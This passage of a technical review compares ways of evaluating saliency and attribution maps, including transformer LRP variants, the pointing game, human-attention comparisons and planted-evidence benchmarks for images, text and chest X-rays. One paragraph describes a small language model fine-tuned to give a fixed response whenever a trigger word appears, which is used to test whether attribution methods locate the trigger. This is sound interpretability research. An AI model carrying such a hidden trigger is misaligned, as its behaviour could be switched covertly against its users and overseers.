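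Achtibat and colleagues instead extended LRP to each operation inside the transformer. An earlier proposal, *XAI for Transformers* (2022), had identified attention heads and normalisation layers as the main causes of unreliable relevance. Its method, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights and the normalisation factor as constants, so that all relevance flows through the value vectors. AttnLRP also treats normalisation as a constant factor, but gives the attention weights a share. When two quantities multiply, each receives half of the relevance of their product. To pass relevance through the softmax, which turns raw scores $x_i$ into attention weights $s_i$, it uses

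$$R(x_i) = x_i\Big(R(s_i) - s_i \sum_j R(s_j)\Big)$$

Suppose one attention step covers two words with raw scores of about 1.39 and 0, which give attention weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and the words' values are the single numbers 1 and 5. The output is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8. The second word contributes more to this output, even though the first has four times its attention weight. CP-LRP assigns relevance of 0.8 and 1.0 to the two values. AttnLRP assigns 0.4 and 0.5 to the values and the same amounts to the attention weights. Its softmax rule then converts the relevance of the weights into −0.44 for the first word's raw score and 0 for the second's. The negative sign makes sense because a higher raw score for the first word would shift attention from the value 5 to the value 1 and lower the output. Relevance is not fully conserved here. Achtibat and colleagues accept the loss because a softmax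 returns equal positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, which acts like a constant that can't be attributed to any input.

In their removal tests, AttnLRP scored highest on every model, including the language model LLaMa 2. On an image transformer, however, most of the gain came from the γ-rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions. CP-LRP scored 2.53 with the basic rule in its linear layers and 6.06 with the γ-rule, while AttnLRP with the γ-rule scored 6.19. As γ grows, the γ-rule turns into the positive-weights rule, so using it to suppress noise also moves the method towards a rule that loses information about which class is being explained. According to *Revisiting LRP*, existing LRP methods for transformers also violate conservation because they ignore the positional encoding, which marks each word's position.

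Recent randomisation tests on transformers give mixed results, partly because they measure similarity differently. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) randomised the attention layers of DeiT, an image transformer, from the top down, and the example maps lost their structure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that rank correlations were low for a network designed to be interpretable, though the ordinary correlation was higher. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised a whole image transformer. A gradient-weighted version of rollout kept a cosine similarity of nearly 1 with its original map, but the two maps agreed less on how the patches ranked and which were at the top. The network's built-in map had a cosine similarity of 0.963, but its overlap in the top tenth of patches was 0.109, about what chance would give.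 Cosine similarity is a poor measure for smooth maps without negative values. For example, the maps (1.1, 1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1, 1.1) rank their parts in opposite order but have a similarity of 0.99.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows, without randomising anything, that AttnLRP can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. Take $f = x_1 x_2 x_3$ at the point (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If a network computes $(x_1 x_2)\,x_3$, AttnLRP first splits 24 equally between $x_1 x_2$ and $x_3$, then splits the first share equally between $x_1$ and $x_2$, so the scores are (6, 6, 12). If a network computes $x_1\,(x_2 x_3)$, the scores are (12, 6, 6). Both networks give the same output for every input, so removing any part of the input has the same effect in both. Two small attention networks without a softmax, which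 computed one function in different orders, had AttnLRP maps with a correlation of only 0.79.

You et al. also compared the methods with leave-one-out scores, a form of occlusion, on the language model BERT. For short film reviews, the average correlation was 0.52 for CP-LRP, 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.08 for rollout. For longer reviews, it was 0.26, 0.25 and 0.04, respectively. These low correlations do not by themselves prove the maps wrong, because leave-one-out misses repeated evidence, which long reviews contain. The result for $x_1 x_2 x_3$ does not depend on leave-one-out scores. The two networks use the same evidence, so at least one of the two AttnLRP maps gives the wrong proportions.

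## Does a map that lands on the right object show what the model used?

Randomising a network's weights can expose a map that hardly depends on them, but it doesn't show what a correct map would look like. The outlines that people have drawn around objects in large photograph collections seem to provide that standard. If a classifier reports a sheep and the map for "sheep" peaks on the sheep, the method appears to work. Zhang and colleagues turned this idea into a test called the pointing game, in the same paper that introduced excitation backprop.

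### The pointing game

The method under test receives a trained classifier, a photograph and a cue, which is the name of a category that annotators have marked in the photograph. It computes a map for that category's score, even if the classifier would not have predicted the category. Only the highest point of the map matters. If that point falls on any marked instance of the category, the method scores a hit, and otherwise a miss. The accuracy for category $c$ is

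$$\text{Acc}_c = \frac{\text{hits}_c}{\text{hits}_c + \text{misses}_c}$$

and the overall score is the plain average over categories, so a rare category counts as much as a common one. A method that hits in 90% of 2,000 pictures of people and in 50% of 100 pictures of sheep scores 70%, although it hit in 88% of the pictures.

Zhang and colleagues added a 15-pixel margin around every marked region to be fair to class activation mapping (CAM), a forerunner of Grad-CAM whose maps had only 7 cells along the shorter side. They had resized the photographs to 224 pixels on that side, so each cell spanned 32 pixels. The margin matters most for small objects, since it turns an object of 20 × 20 pixels into a target of 50 × 50, more than six times the area.

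Because a large object is easy to hit, they also reported scores for a difficult subset of images, in which the cued category covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category is present. The images came from the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set (VOC07), which has 4,952 images with boxes around the objects, and from COCO, where they used 40,137 images with exact outlines for 80 categories. The table gives their results in percent for GoogleNet, an image network whose output layer they retrained on each collection.

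| Map | VOC07, all | VOC07, difficult | COCO, all | COCO, difficult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 69.5 | 42.6 | 27.7 | 19.4 |
| LRP | 72.8 | 50.2 | 40.2 | 32.7 |
| Gradient | 79.3 | 61.4 | 42.6 | 36.3 |
| CAM | 80.8 | 61.9 | 41.6 | 35.0 |
| Excitation backprop | 79.3 | 60.4 | 43.6 | 37.1 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 85.1 | 72.3 | 53.8 | 48.3 |

The first row is a baseline that always points at the middle of the picture, without using the network or the picture's content. It is right 69.5% of the time on VOC07 because people tend to center what they photograph. LRP beat this baseline by only 3.3 points, and on an older network called CNN-S it fell below the baseline, at 68.1%. Contrastive excitation backprop beat the baseline by 15.6 points on all images and 29.7 on the difficult ones. All the methods explained the same network, so differences in classification accuracy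 cannot explain the gaps between them. Differences in processing may explain part of the gaps, since Zhang and colleagues used separate images to choose the layer for their own maps and slightly blurred the gradient and LRP maps.

Three years later Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, repeated the game with newer methods and two other networks. Their own method searches for the region of a fixed area that keeps the class score as high as possible when everything else is blurred, which makes it a search for sufficient evidence. These are their results on the difficult images:

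| Map | VOC07, VGG-16 | VOC07, ResNet-50 | COCO, VGG-16 | COCO, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image centre | 42.4 | 42.4 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| Gradient | 56.9 | 56.8 | 31.4 | 29.4 |
| Excitation backprop | 56.6 | 70.8 | 32.8 | 43.9 |
| Contrastive excitation backprop | 66.5 | 82.1 | 44.3 | 53.6 |
| RISE | 75.1 | 78.8 | 45.3 | 50.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.0 | 82.3 | 49.0 | 52.3 |
| Extremal perturbations | 76.1 | 78.7 | 45.9 | 51.5 |

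Contrastive excitation backprop ranked behind all three newer methods on VGG-16 but tied with Grad-CAM for first on ResNet-50. A method's rank on one network therefore does not reliably predict its rank on another.

RISE and extremal perturbations are the two methods here that change the picture and record the network's response, yet on ResNet-50 they score lower than two methods that don't. They are not necessarily worse at finding the evidence. An extremal perturbation is a mask that either keeps or blurs each pixel, so it has no highest point. Fong and colleagues had to add up masks of four sizes and blur the sum heavily to get one, and some of the method's score must depend on that conversion.

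### Pointing at an object and covering it

Zhang and colleagues also used about 50,000 ImageNet photographs to test whether the maps could produce a box around the main object. They kept the parts of each map above a threshold, drew the tightest box around them and compared it with the annotators' box. They scored the match by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover together, and counted a value below 0.5 as an error.

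This score reversed the order of the two excitation backprop methods. The contrastive maps led to errors on 57.0% of the images and the plain maps on 38.7%, the lowest rate of all the methods. The error rate was 41.6% for the gradient, 48.1% for CAM and 57.8% for LRP. The threshold does not explain the reversal, because Zhang and colleagues tuned it separately for each method.

They attribute this to the contrastive map usually marking only the part of an object that best separates its class from others, whereas the plain map covers more of the object. If an elephant's head fills 30% of the box around the animal, a perfect box around the head has an IoU of 0.3 and counts as an error, while a point on the head counts as a hit. If the network recognises elephants by their heads, the smaller map is also the more faithful one, even though its size lowers its box score.

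Object size had a similar effect when they matched phrases from photo captions to regions of the photo. The top-ranked region was correct for 28.5% of phrases with plain maps and 26.2% with contrastive maps. For small regions, contrastive maps did better, at 21.2% compared with 15.0% for plain maps.

More recent scores give equally mixed rankings. *On Thin Ice* (Zhou, Aghakishiyeva and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods on a network that detects harbour seals in drone photographs of Glacier Bay, Alaska. Two of them, LayerCAM and HiResCAM, are relatives of Grad-CAM. The third, LIME, fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered copies of the picture. The map's highest point fell inside the box around a seal in 94.7% of cases for LayerCAM, 92.4% for LIME and 69.7% for HiResCAM. But LIME came last on the share of strongly highlighted pixels that lay inside the boxes, with 48.8%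 against 58.6% for HiResCAM and 67.7% for LayerCAM.

Location scores are still a standard way to evaluate maps. *Saliency-Bench* applies the pointing game and IoU to eight annotated image collections. For vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, *Bits, Not Boxes* (2026) uses the pointing game to compare maps from different layers. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds the energy pointing game, which measures the fraction of a map's positive total that falls inside the outline. This score needs neither a single highest point nor a threshold. *READ* (Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues, 2026) still uses the centre baseline, comparing its maps of video classifiers with a centre map and a random one.

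### Comparing maps with people

An outline around a whole object is only a rough record of what a person would point to. Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) collected a more precise record in *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*. They gave online workers a blurred photograph, a question about it and the correct answer, and asked them to sharpen just enough of the photograph for someone else to answer the question. A second group answered 78.7% of the questions correctly from the partly sharpened photographs, compared with 80.0% from the originals. The sharpened regions therefore gave people nearly all the evidence they needed.

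Das and colleagues compared these human maps with the attention weights of two networks that answer questions about images. They reduced every map to a 14 × 14 grid and computed rank correlations on 1,374 question-image pairs. The networks' attention maps had average correlations between 0.25 and 0.26 with the human maps, while two people's maps for the same question had a correlation of 0.62.

A third kind of map matched the human maps better than the networks' attention maps did. It came from a program that predicts where people's eyes rest when they look at a picture without a task, so it had no access to the question or to either network. Its correlation with the human maps was 0.50, and even a plain central blob reached 0.46. Das and colleagues therefore removed every human map that correlated positively with the central blob. On the remaining maps, the eye-movement program's correlation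 fell to −0.06, while the networks' attention maps scored between 0.04 and 0.11. The attention maps contained some information about where the answer was, but very little.

They concluded that the networks did not seem to look at the same regions as people. But the networks may have used the same regions without their attention weights showing it, and a correlation with human maps cannot tell us which explanation is right.

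The same ambiguity matters more in medical images. CheXlocalize contains chest X-rays on which two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding. Three other radiologists marked the same X-rays to provide a human benchmark. Of the seven attribution methods tested on the collection, Grad-CAM generally did best, but its hit rate was on average 29.4% worse than this benchmark. The gap was especially large for small findings and complicated shapes. The network was very good at detecting whether an X-ray contained tubes, wires or other support devices, but Grad-CAM's highest point fell inside the outline of these devices only 35.5% of the time. Either the network recognised the devices by something outside the outline or Grad-CAM put the peak in the wrong place.

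### From location to evidence

Suppose the map for "boat" peaks on the hull. To conclude that the classifier used the hull, we have to assume that it relies on boats and not on their surroundings. We also have to assume that the map would have peaked somewhere else if the classifier had relied on something else. Bayes' rule makes the second assumption precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{object used} \mid \text{hit})}{P(\text{context used} \mid \text{hit})} = \frac{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{object used})}{P(\text{hit} \mid \text{context used})} \times \frac{P(\text{object used})}{P(\text{context used})}$$

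A hit is evidence that the classifier used the object only if hits are more likely when it used the object than when it used the context. The pointing game measures how often hits occur overall, not this difference.

Ranking methods by how often they hit the right object can give the opposite order from ranking them by how strongly a hit indicates that the model used it. Suppose a classifier relies on the boat in half of its pictures and on the water in the other half, and a map scores a hit when it lands on the boat. A perfectly faithful map scores 50%, and every hit correctly indicates that the classifier used the boat. A second method hits 90% of the time when the classifier used the boat and 60% of the time when it used the water, perhaps because boats are large and central. It scores 75%, but after a hit the probability that the classifier used the boat is only 60%. A separate object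 detector that always finds the boat scores 100%, but it has no connection with the classifier, so a hit leaves that probability at the original 50%. The eye-movement program in the experiment by Das and colleagues is a real example, since it outscored the networks' own attention without any information about the networks.

The assumption about the object is doubtful too. Zhang and colleagues' map for "sink" peaked on the faucet, and their map for "skis" peaked on the ski poles. They presented both as failures and attributed them to the network, because sinks and faucets usually appear together. The network had learned from labels for whole images, so nothing in its training distinguished the sink from the faucet above it. If the network did rely on the faucet, the map was right even though the pointing game counted it as a miss.

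*MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about X-rays. Earlier researchers had found that a pneumonia classifier sometimes relied on the small letters that mark a patient's left or right side.

Their own network lets us score a map whose relation to the decision is known. It cuts an X-ray into 64 patches, classifies each one separately and averages the results. In its simplest form, the map is the list of patch results, so its highest point is always the patch that contributed most to the average. On CheXlocalize, the map's highest point fell inside the radiologists' outline in 48.5% of cases, averaged over the ten findings. The figure was 81.4% for a radiologist and 37.6% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network that classified these findings about equally well.

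For enlarged hearts, the patch map hit in 26.9% of cases and the radiologist in 97.2%. Wienholt and colleagues attribute such differences to people outlining the whole heart, while maps usually highlight only the edges that matter to the network. If so, the low score reflects a difference between the network and the radiologist, and a better attribution method would not raise it. In one X-ray that their network wrongly classified as showing a collapsed lung, the patch map followed a chest tube. This points to a possible cause of the error, which a map that stayed on the lung would not have revealed.

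A map that highlights a real abnormality doesn't show that the network has diagnosed it correctly. *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?* (Zain, Mahamud and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,528 integrated-gradients maps from three networks with boxes drawn by several radiologists. When the networks gave a wrong diagnosis, the maps often still concentrated on real abnormalities more than they would have by chance. One network's maps highlighted more than half of the findings it missed. On correct predictions, the overlap was small, with at most 15.3% of a map's total attribution inside the boxes for any of the networks. Someone who checked the predictions by looking for a highlighted abnormality would accept many errors.

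*Do Navigation VLA Models Ground What They Are Told?* (2026) reports a similar result outside medicine. It examines models that choose a robot's next movement from camera images and written instructions, such as to turn at a named landmark. Across 60 combinations of model, map and type of input, the maps located the landmark 11.4% to 65.4% of the time. If finding the landmark led to good movements, acceptable movements should be more common when the map located it. The difference in how often movements were acceptable ranged from −4.9 to +4.6 percentage points and was negative slightly more often than positive. For some models, its sign depended on whether the map came from attention or from the gradient. The models may not have needed the landmark for many of these movements, or the maps may not have shown where they found it.

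### Telling two classes apart

Despite these objections, location tests can still detect a method whose map stays the same whichever object is cued. This use is close to the stated aim of Zhang and colleagues, who wanted the pointing game to measure how well a map separates the cued object from others in a crowded scene. If a picture contains a cat and a dog that do not overlap, a method that returns the same map for both can hit at most one of them, so it cannot score above 50% over the two cues. Sixt and colleagues demonstrated this failure for the positive-weights rule, and the pointing game can detect it without access to the network's weights.

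Zhang and colleagues showed how much the difficult subset depends on this ability by applying the contrastive subtraction to deconvolution, an older method that discards negative signals as it works back through the network. Deconvolution's score on the difficult VOC07 images rose from 49.4% to 67.7%. The images and the network stayed the same, so the improvement came from the subtraction. The same subtraction did not help CAM, because CAM's map for "not this class" is the negative of its original map, and subtracting it leaves the highest point in the same place.

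Even here, we have to assume that the network uses different evidence for the two classes. If it recognises both the sink and the faucet by the faucet, a faithful method will point to the faucet both times and be marked wrong for the sink. The separate object detector still gets a perfect score, since it can find the cat when given "cat" and the dog when given "dog". A high score shows that the method separates the classes, but the network may separate them in some other way.

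One alternative is to take the reference location from the model itself. *AnswerMap* (2026) compares a vision-language model's maps with the point the model gives when asked to locate something in the picture. This comparison still works when the model finds the wrong object, because a faithful map should then be wrong in the same way. As a control, the experiment kept the model's point but computed the map from a blank image. The match fell exactly to chance, so the wording of the question alone could not have produced it. However, the point is another output of the model and may depend on evidence elsewhere in the picture.

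Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct check on the seals by altering the pictures. When they covered the most important segments in or near each seal's box, the detector stopped detecting the seal in 97.3% of cases. The detector therefore needed the seals' bodies for nearly all of these detections, whatever else it used. HiResCAM's highest point missed the box for 40 of 132 seals. Some of those points may lie just outside a box, but it would be hard to argue that the rest correctly show a detector relying on the ice.

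## How do the methods score when the true evidence is known?

Researchers learned what that detector needed by covering the seals after it had been trained. They can also fix the evidence beforehand, by planting it in the training data or by building a network in which certain inputs cannot affect the output. A newer approach starts with regions that experts have marked and keeps only the cases where editing the region changes the model's answer.

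### Planted objects and relabelled birds

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Their dataset, BAM, combines each of ten objects with each of ten scenes 1,000 times, so the object gives no clue to the scene. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. Removing the objects raised the scene network's accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%, but lowered the object network's to 9.7%, about the same as guessing. Replacing the scenery with grey had the opposite effect.

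A correct map should therefore give a pasted dog more weight for the object network than for the scene network. Among the attribution methods, Grad-CAM's maps changed most between the two networks. Guided backprop drew the dog's edges for both. Yang and Kim also counted how often the dog scored lower, for the scene network, than the scenery it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient did best on this measure. They also did best when the researchers adjusted a dog-shaped patch until adding it left the network's class scores almost unchanged. In over 80% of the pictures, most other methods scored the region much higher with the patch than without it.

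In a further experiment, every training picture of a bamboo forest contained a dog and no other scene did. Removing the dog from test pictures cut the accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. The network had learned to use the dog, but it still recognised most bamboo forests without one, so for many of these pictures a map that ignored the dog might have correctly shown what the network used.

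Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, made this objection to BAM and to similar datasets. Their remedy was to destroy the other evidence. They took photographs of two kinds of bird, kept each label with probability $r$ and flipped it otherwise. They then altered part of every picture whose new label was "positive", for instance by adding a watermark or shifting the hue. A network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

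$$p^* = \max(r,\, 1 - r)$$

With $r = 0.5$, the birds carry no information. The chance of getting 95% of 200 test pictures right by luck is then about $10^{-44}$, so a network that reaches that accuracy must use the alteration.

The evidence can also include an area where nothing was added. If positive pictures have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, a network may classify a picture as negative because the top has no watermark. Zhou and colleagues therefore counted every area that an alteration could have occupied as correct, and measured the share of the map's total absolute value that fell within those areas. For a network with nearly perfect accuracy, this share should be close to 100%.

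The study trained 100 networks and tested five methods on the 70 that exceeded 95% accuracy. The best was SHAP, a family of methods that estimate Shapley values. On average, it put 69% of its total attribution inside the correct area, which covered 40% of the picture. An even spread would have put 40% there, so SHAP did better than that, but almost a third of its attribution still fell on pixels that could not have helped. The methods usually detected a watermark better when its presence was the evidence than when its absence was. For most methods, the share inside the correct area barely rose during training, even as the networks came to depend more on the alteration.

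When the same trick was applied to text, attention weights largely missed the evidence. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in reviews labelled positive and to "a" in those labelled negative. A recurrent network with an attention layer classified over 97% of the reviews correctly, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention. Their share of attention averaged 10.3% over 11 training runs. The network may have moved information from the articles to neighbouring words before the attention step. If so, the weights correctly describe that step but don't show which words the information came from.

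Networks that first select some words and then classify each review using only those words did much better, and nearly all the words they selected were articles. But when only half of each review contained informative articles, they also selected some articles from the other half, which a reader could mistake for evidence.

### A question that selects the object

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, used computer-drawn scenes of 3 to 10 coloured solids on a plain grey surface. A typical question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. Only one object fits the description, so a correct map should highlight that object. The network they tested answered 98.2% of these simple questions correctly. Since neither the background nor the other objects reveal the sphere's material, the network almost certainly used the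 sphere, though it might also have used a shadow.

The first measure is the share of each map's total that fell on the target object. For an object of N pixels, the second measure is how many of the map's N highest-scoring pixels fell on it. The table gives both results for correctly answered questions, along with the share of the map's total that fell on any object.

| Method | Share on target | Top pixels on target | Share on any object |
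|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

This nearly reverses the BAM results. Grad-CAM comes last here, and guided backprop beats the plain gradient. Differences between the networks probably explain this. In the ResNet-50 that Yang and Kim used, the last grid of activations feeds into a plain average, so the gradient is the same in every cell and Grad-CAM loses nothing by averaging it. In the CLEVR-XAI network, the question enters only after the last grid and makes some places matter more than others, so the gradient differs from cell to cell. Grad-CAM loses this information when it averages the gradient.

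The high score for excitation backprop seems to contradict Sixt and colleagues, who found that its maps hardly depend on the class. Arras and colleagues suggest that the problem becomes serious only in networks much deeper than their 12-layer network. Another possible reason is that Sixt and colleagues changed the output while keeping the input the same. In CLEVR-XAI the question is part of the input, so a new question changes the activations that the method uses. A method can therefore find the right sphere for a question and still give almost the same map for the answer "metal" as for "rubber".

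These scores are also close to the best each method could achieve. Arras and colleagues tried several versions of each method and ten ways to merge the three colour channels, then reported the combination that scored highest on the same benchmark. The score of integrated gradients drops from 0.71 to 0.27 when the baseline is black instead of grey. Someone with an ordinary photograph can't choose settings this way, because they don't know the true evidence to check the results against.

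### Shortcuts the user does not know about

Developers who use maps to look for faults often do not know which fault to expect. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, simulated this with X-rays of hands and knees and with photographs of dogs. They added a signal (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training pictures of one class. To confirm that a network had learned to rely on the signal, they added it to pictures that the network had placed in other classes. They counted the network as spurious if it then moved more than 85% of those pictures to the signal's class. A normal network had to move less than 10% for every signal and class.

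The attribution maps could reveal the signal when it was a tag or stripes and the researchers knew what to look for. They worked less well when it was a blurred background. The maps could also highlight a tag for a normal network that ignored it, so they did not always show the evidence a network used.

On pictures without the spurious signal, the methods could not reliably distinguish networks that relied on it from normal ones. This can happen even when a map is perfectly faithful, because an X-ray without a tag has no tag to highlight, and its map may look normal. A developer who does not suspect the tag has no particular reason to pick out tagged X-rays, and so may never see a map that reveals the problem.

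Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Some saw maps made with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the picture. Others saw another kind of explanation or none. Participants who were not warned about possible shortcuts did not detect them with any of the explanations. The maps were ineffective even with a warning. The only method that helped was one that tests for a concept the user has named in advance, and it helped only with visible signals.

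The maps may still contain information about whether a network uses a shortcut. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replaced the person with a second classifier. For each shortcut, they trained 100 networks that used it and 100 that did not, on simple pictures of shapes. The classifier learned from the maps of 70 networks of each kind and then had to sort maps from the remaining 60. It sorted 80% of maps correctly when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. Guessing would give 50%. For pictures from the shortcut's class, it was right at least 84% of the time, even when the shortcut was missing.

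Cardozo and colleagues also found a fault in the earlier measures. Adebayo and colleagues had compared maps from spurious and normal networks by structural similarity, taking a high value to mean that the maps did not reveal the shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues tested this measure on an ideal set of maps, which always highlighted the shortcut when it mattered, and on a set of pure noise. The similarity was 0.991 for the ideal maps and 0.996 for the noise, so the measure barely distinguished them. Their own classifier was right for 82% of the ideal maps and 51% of the noise.

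Developers cannot use this to find unknown shortcuts, because the second classifier needs many networks already known to have the shortcut. The classifier may also recognise a side effect of the altered training data instead of the evidence for a particular prediction. Natural shortcuts are likely to be even harder to detect. Adebayo and colleagues mention a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner. A scanner can leave slight traces in every pixel, so there may be no particular region for a map to highlight.

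### Networks with inputs that cannot matter

Training always leaves some doubt about what a network has learned. Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *XAI-Units*, avoid this by setting the weights of small networks by hand. Each network isolates one kind of behaviour, such as an input that cancels another or an input whose effect depends on a category. One of them has inputs that add the same amount to the score of every class. A two-class version with three inputs could be

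$$z_A = 2x_1 + x_3, \qquad z_B = x_2 + x_3$$

The softmax turns these scores into a probability for class A:

$$p_A = \frac{e^{z_A}}{e^{z_A} + e^{z_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,x_2 - 2x_1}}$$

The input $x_3$ affects the score $z_A$ but cannot affect the probability, so whether it belongs to the evidence depends on which of these two outputs the map is meant to explain.

On this test, integrated gradients, gradient times input and several other methods assigned no importance to the irrelevant inputs. DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, had an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this error to Captum, a widely used software library, which applied a correction step to the wrong output. When they computed the contributions to the class scores and corrected those instead, the error fell to zero. A method can therefore score poorly on a benchmark because of a software error.

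Methods are harder to score on inputs that do matter, because someone has to decide how much credit each input should get. Lee and colleagues derive most of their correct answers by setting inputs to a baseline value and recording how the output changes, which is close to what occlusion and the Shapley value do. For inputs that cancel each other out, a method that samples Shapley values had an error of 0.055, against 0.175 for integrated gradients. KernelSHAP, which estimates the same values by fitting a linear model, had an error of 0.470, so most of its error probably comes from the estimation.

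The collection also includes a small language model, fine-tuned to give a fixed response whenever a trigger word appears in the prompt. In the most reliable version, removing one word at a time put 100% of the attribution on the trigger. Sampled Shapley values put 67% there, LIME 37% and integrated gradients 4%. This is the easiest possible case for removing words, because the trigger is necessary and no other word repeats its information. In the less reliable version, no method put more than 8% on the trigger.

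### X-ray regions checked by editing

Real photographs and scans have no planted evidence, so in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with boxes that experts drew around abnormalities in chest X-rays. They then edit the X-rays to check whether a vision-language model depends on the boxed regions. The X-rays come from three public collections, ImaGenome, VinDr-CXR and PadChest-GR. The study uses them to ask 6,170 questions of the form "Is there evidence of cardiomegaly in the image?" (an enlarged heart).

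A question has to pass three filters, separately for each model. First, the model must answer it correctly. Second, the model must change its answer when an image editor called RadEdit repaints the inside of the box to remove the finding. Third, the model must keep its original answer when RadEdit repaints everything outside the box, once to remove the finding and once to remove any abnormality. Together, the filters show that the region is necessary for the answer and that the answer doesn't change after just any edit.

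Xiong and colleagues applied this to six open models with between 3 and 12 billion parameters: two versions each of Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and MedGemma, which is trained on medical data. The models answered either directly or after writing out their reasoning. The resulting benchmark, MedGround-Bench, has 1,880 samples with direct answers and 2,060 with reasoning. These 3,940 samples are only about 5% of the combinations of model and question.

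Most of the rest failed even though the answer was correct. Gemma3-4B, for example, answered about 85% of the ImaGenome questions correctly, but only 3% passed all three filters. Every question asks about a finding that the experts had marked, so the right answer is always yes, and a model that tends to say yes can do well without using the finding. A benchmark that treated the experts' boxes as the true evidence for every correct answer would have included all these cases.

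They then tested 11 existing methods and one of their own, MedFocus. They turned each map into boxes around its highest-scoring areas and compared these with the verified region. Overlap is the intersection over union (IoU), precision is the share of the highlighted area that lies in the verified region, and recall is the share of the verified region that is highlighted. These are the percentages for direct answers:

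| Method | ImaGenome overlap | ImaGenome precision | ImaGenome recall | VinDr-CXR overlap | PadChest-GR overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 2.70 | 12.70 | 3.30 | 0.70 | 2.77 |
| LRP | 5.67 | 22.61 | 6.84 | 1.93 | 4.12 |
| Asking the model for a box | 8.24 | 15.24 | 17.73 | 2.45 | 7.55 |
| Integrated gradients | 11.71 | 46.39 | 13.45 | 9.38 | 13.06 |
| Best attention head | 15.87 | 48.17 | 19.12 | 6.93 | 14.33 |
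| RISE | 19.17 | 50.35 | 24.18 | 10.14 | 16.80 |
| Occlusion | 22.16 | 60.25 | 36.72 | 13.62 | 20.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 30.54 | 44.40 | 65.42 | 7.40 | 18.28 |
| Grad-CAM | 34.47 | 44.81 | 80.62 | 8.53 | 20.33 |
| Asking for a description, then outlining it | 37.62 | 46.62 | 74.64 | 8.33 | 21.76 |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.24 | 39.25 | 99.90 | 7.73 | 22.73 |
| MedFocus | 54.28 | 64.65 | 80.06 | 14.86 | 33.02 |

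Xiong and colleagues used 144 separate questions to select the best attention head for each model, but even that head's weights overlap the verified region by only 15.9% on ImaGenome. Attention rollout and LRP do much worse. Gradient-weighted attention, the method of Chefer and colleagues, seems to be the best existing method at 39.2%, but this figure is misleading.

If $T$ is the area of the verified region, $P$ the highlighted area and $I$ the area they share, then

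$$\text{precision} = \frac{I}{P}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{I}{T}, \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{I}{P + T - I}$$

When recall is 100%, $I = T$ and the overlap equals the precision, $T/P$. The method had a recall of 99.9% on ImaGenome and 100% on the other two collections. Boxes that never miss a finding, wherever it lies in the chest, must cover nearly the whole picture. The method's overlap is then the share of the picture that the verified region takes up, about 39% on ImaGenome, 23% on PadChest-GR and 8% on VinDr-CXR.

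Highlighting the entire X-ray would score roughly the same as these figures, so they serve as a baseline, like the image centre in the pointing game. None of the other existing methods reaches this baseline on ImaGenome or PadChest-GR. Occlusion, RISE, integrated gradients, Grad-CAM and the outlined descriptions reach it on VinDr-CXR, where the findings are small.

Using the same threshold to turn every method's maps into boxes may have lowered the scores, so Xiong and colleagues tuned the threshold for three methods on the 144 separate questions. Across all three collections, the overlap rose from 14.0% to 25.3% for the attention head, from 13.2% to 26.4% for integrated gradients and from 20.4% to 25.8% for occlusion. Highlighting the whole picture would score about 26.3% on the same samples, so by this measure even the tuned maps were no more useful than that.

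However, a faithful map can score badly on overlap if the model needs only one corner of the verified region, because the map will cover only that corner. Editing the whole region at once shows that the model needs something in it, but not that the model uses all of it. Precision, the share of the highlighted area that lies in the verified region, is fairer to small maps. Occlusion's precision on ImaGenome is 60%, compared with 65% for MedFocus, and it is higher than that of MedFocus on the other two collections.

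### Does MedFocus have an advantage?

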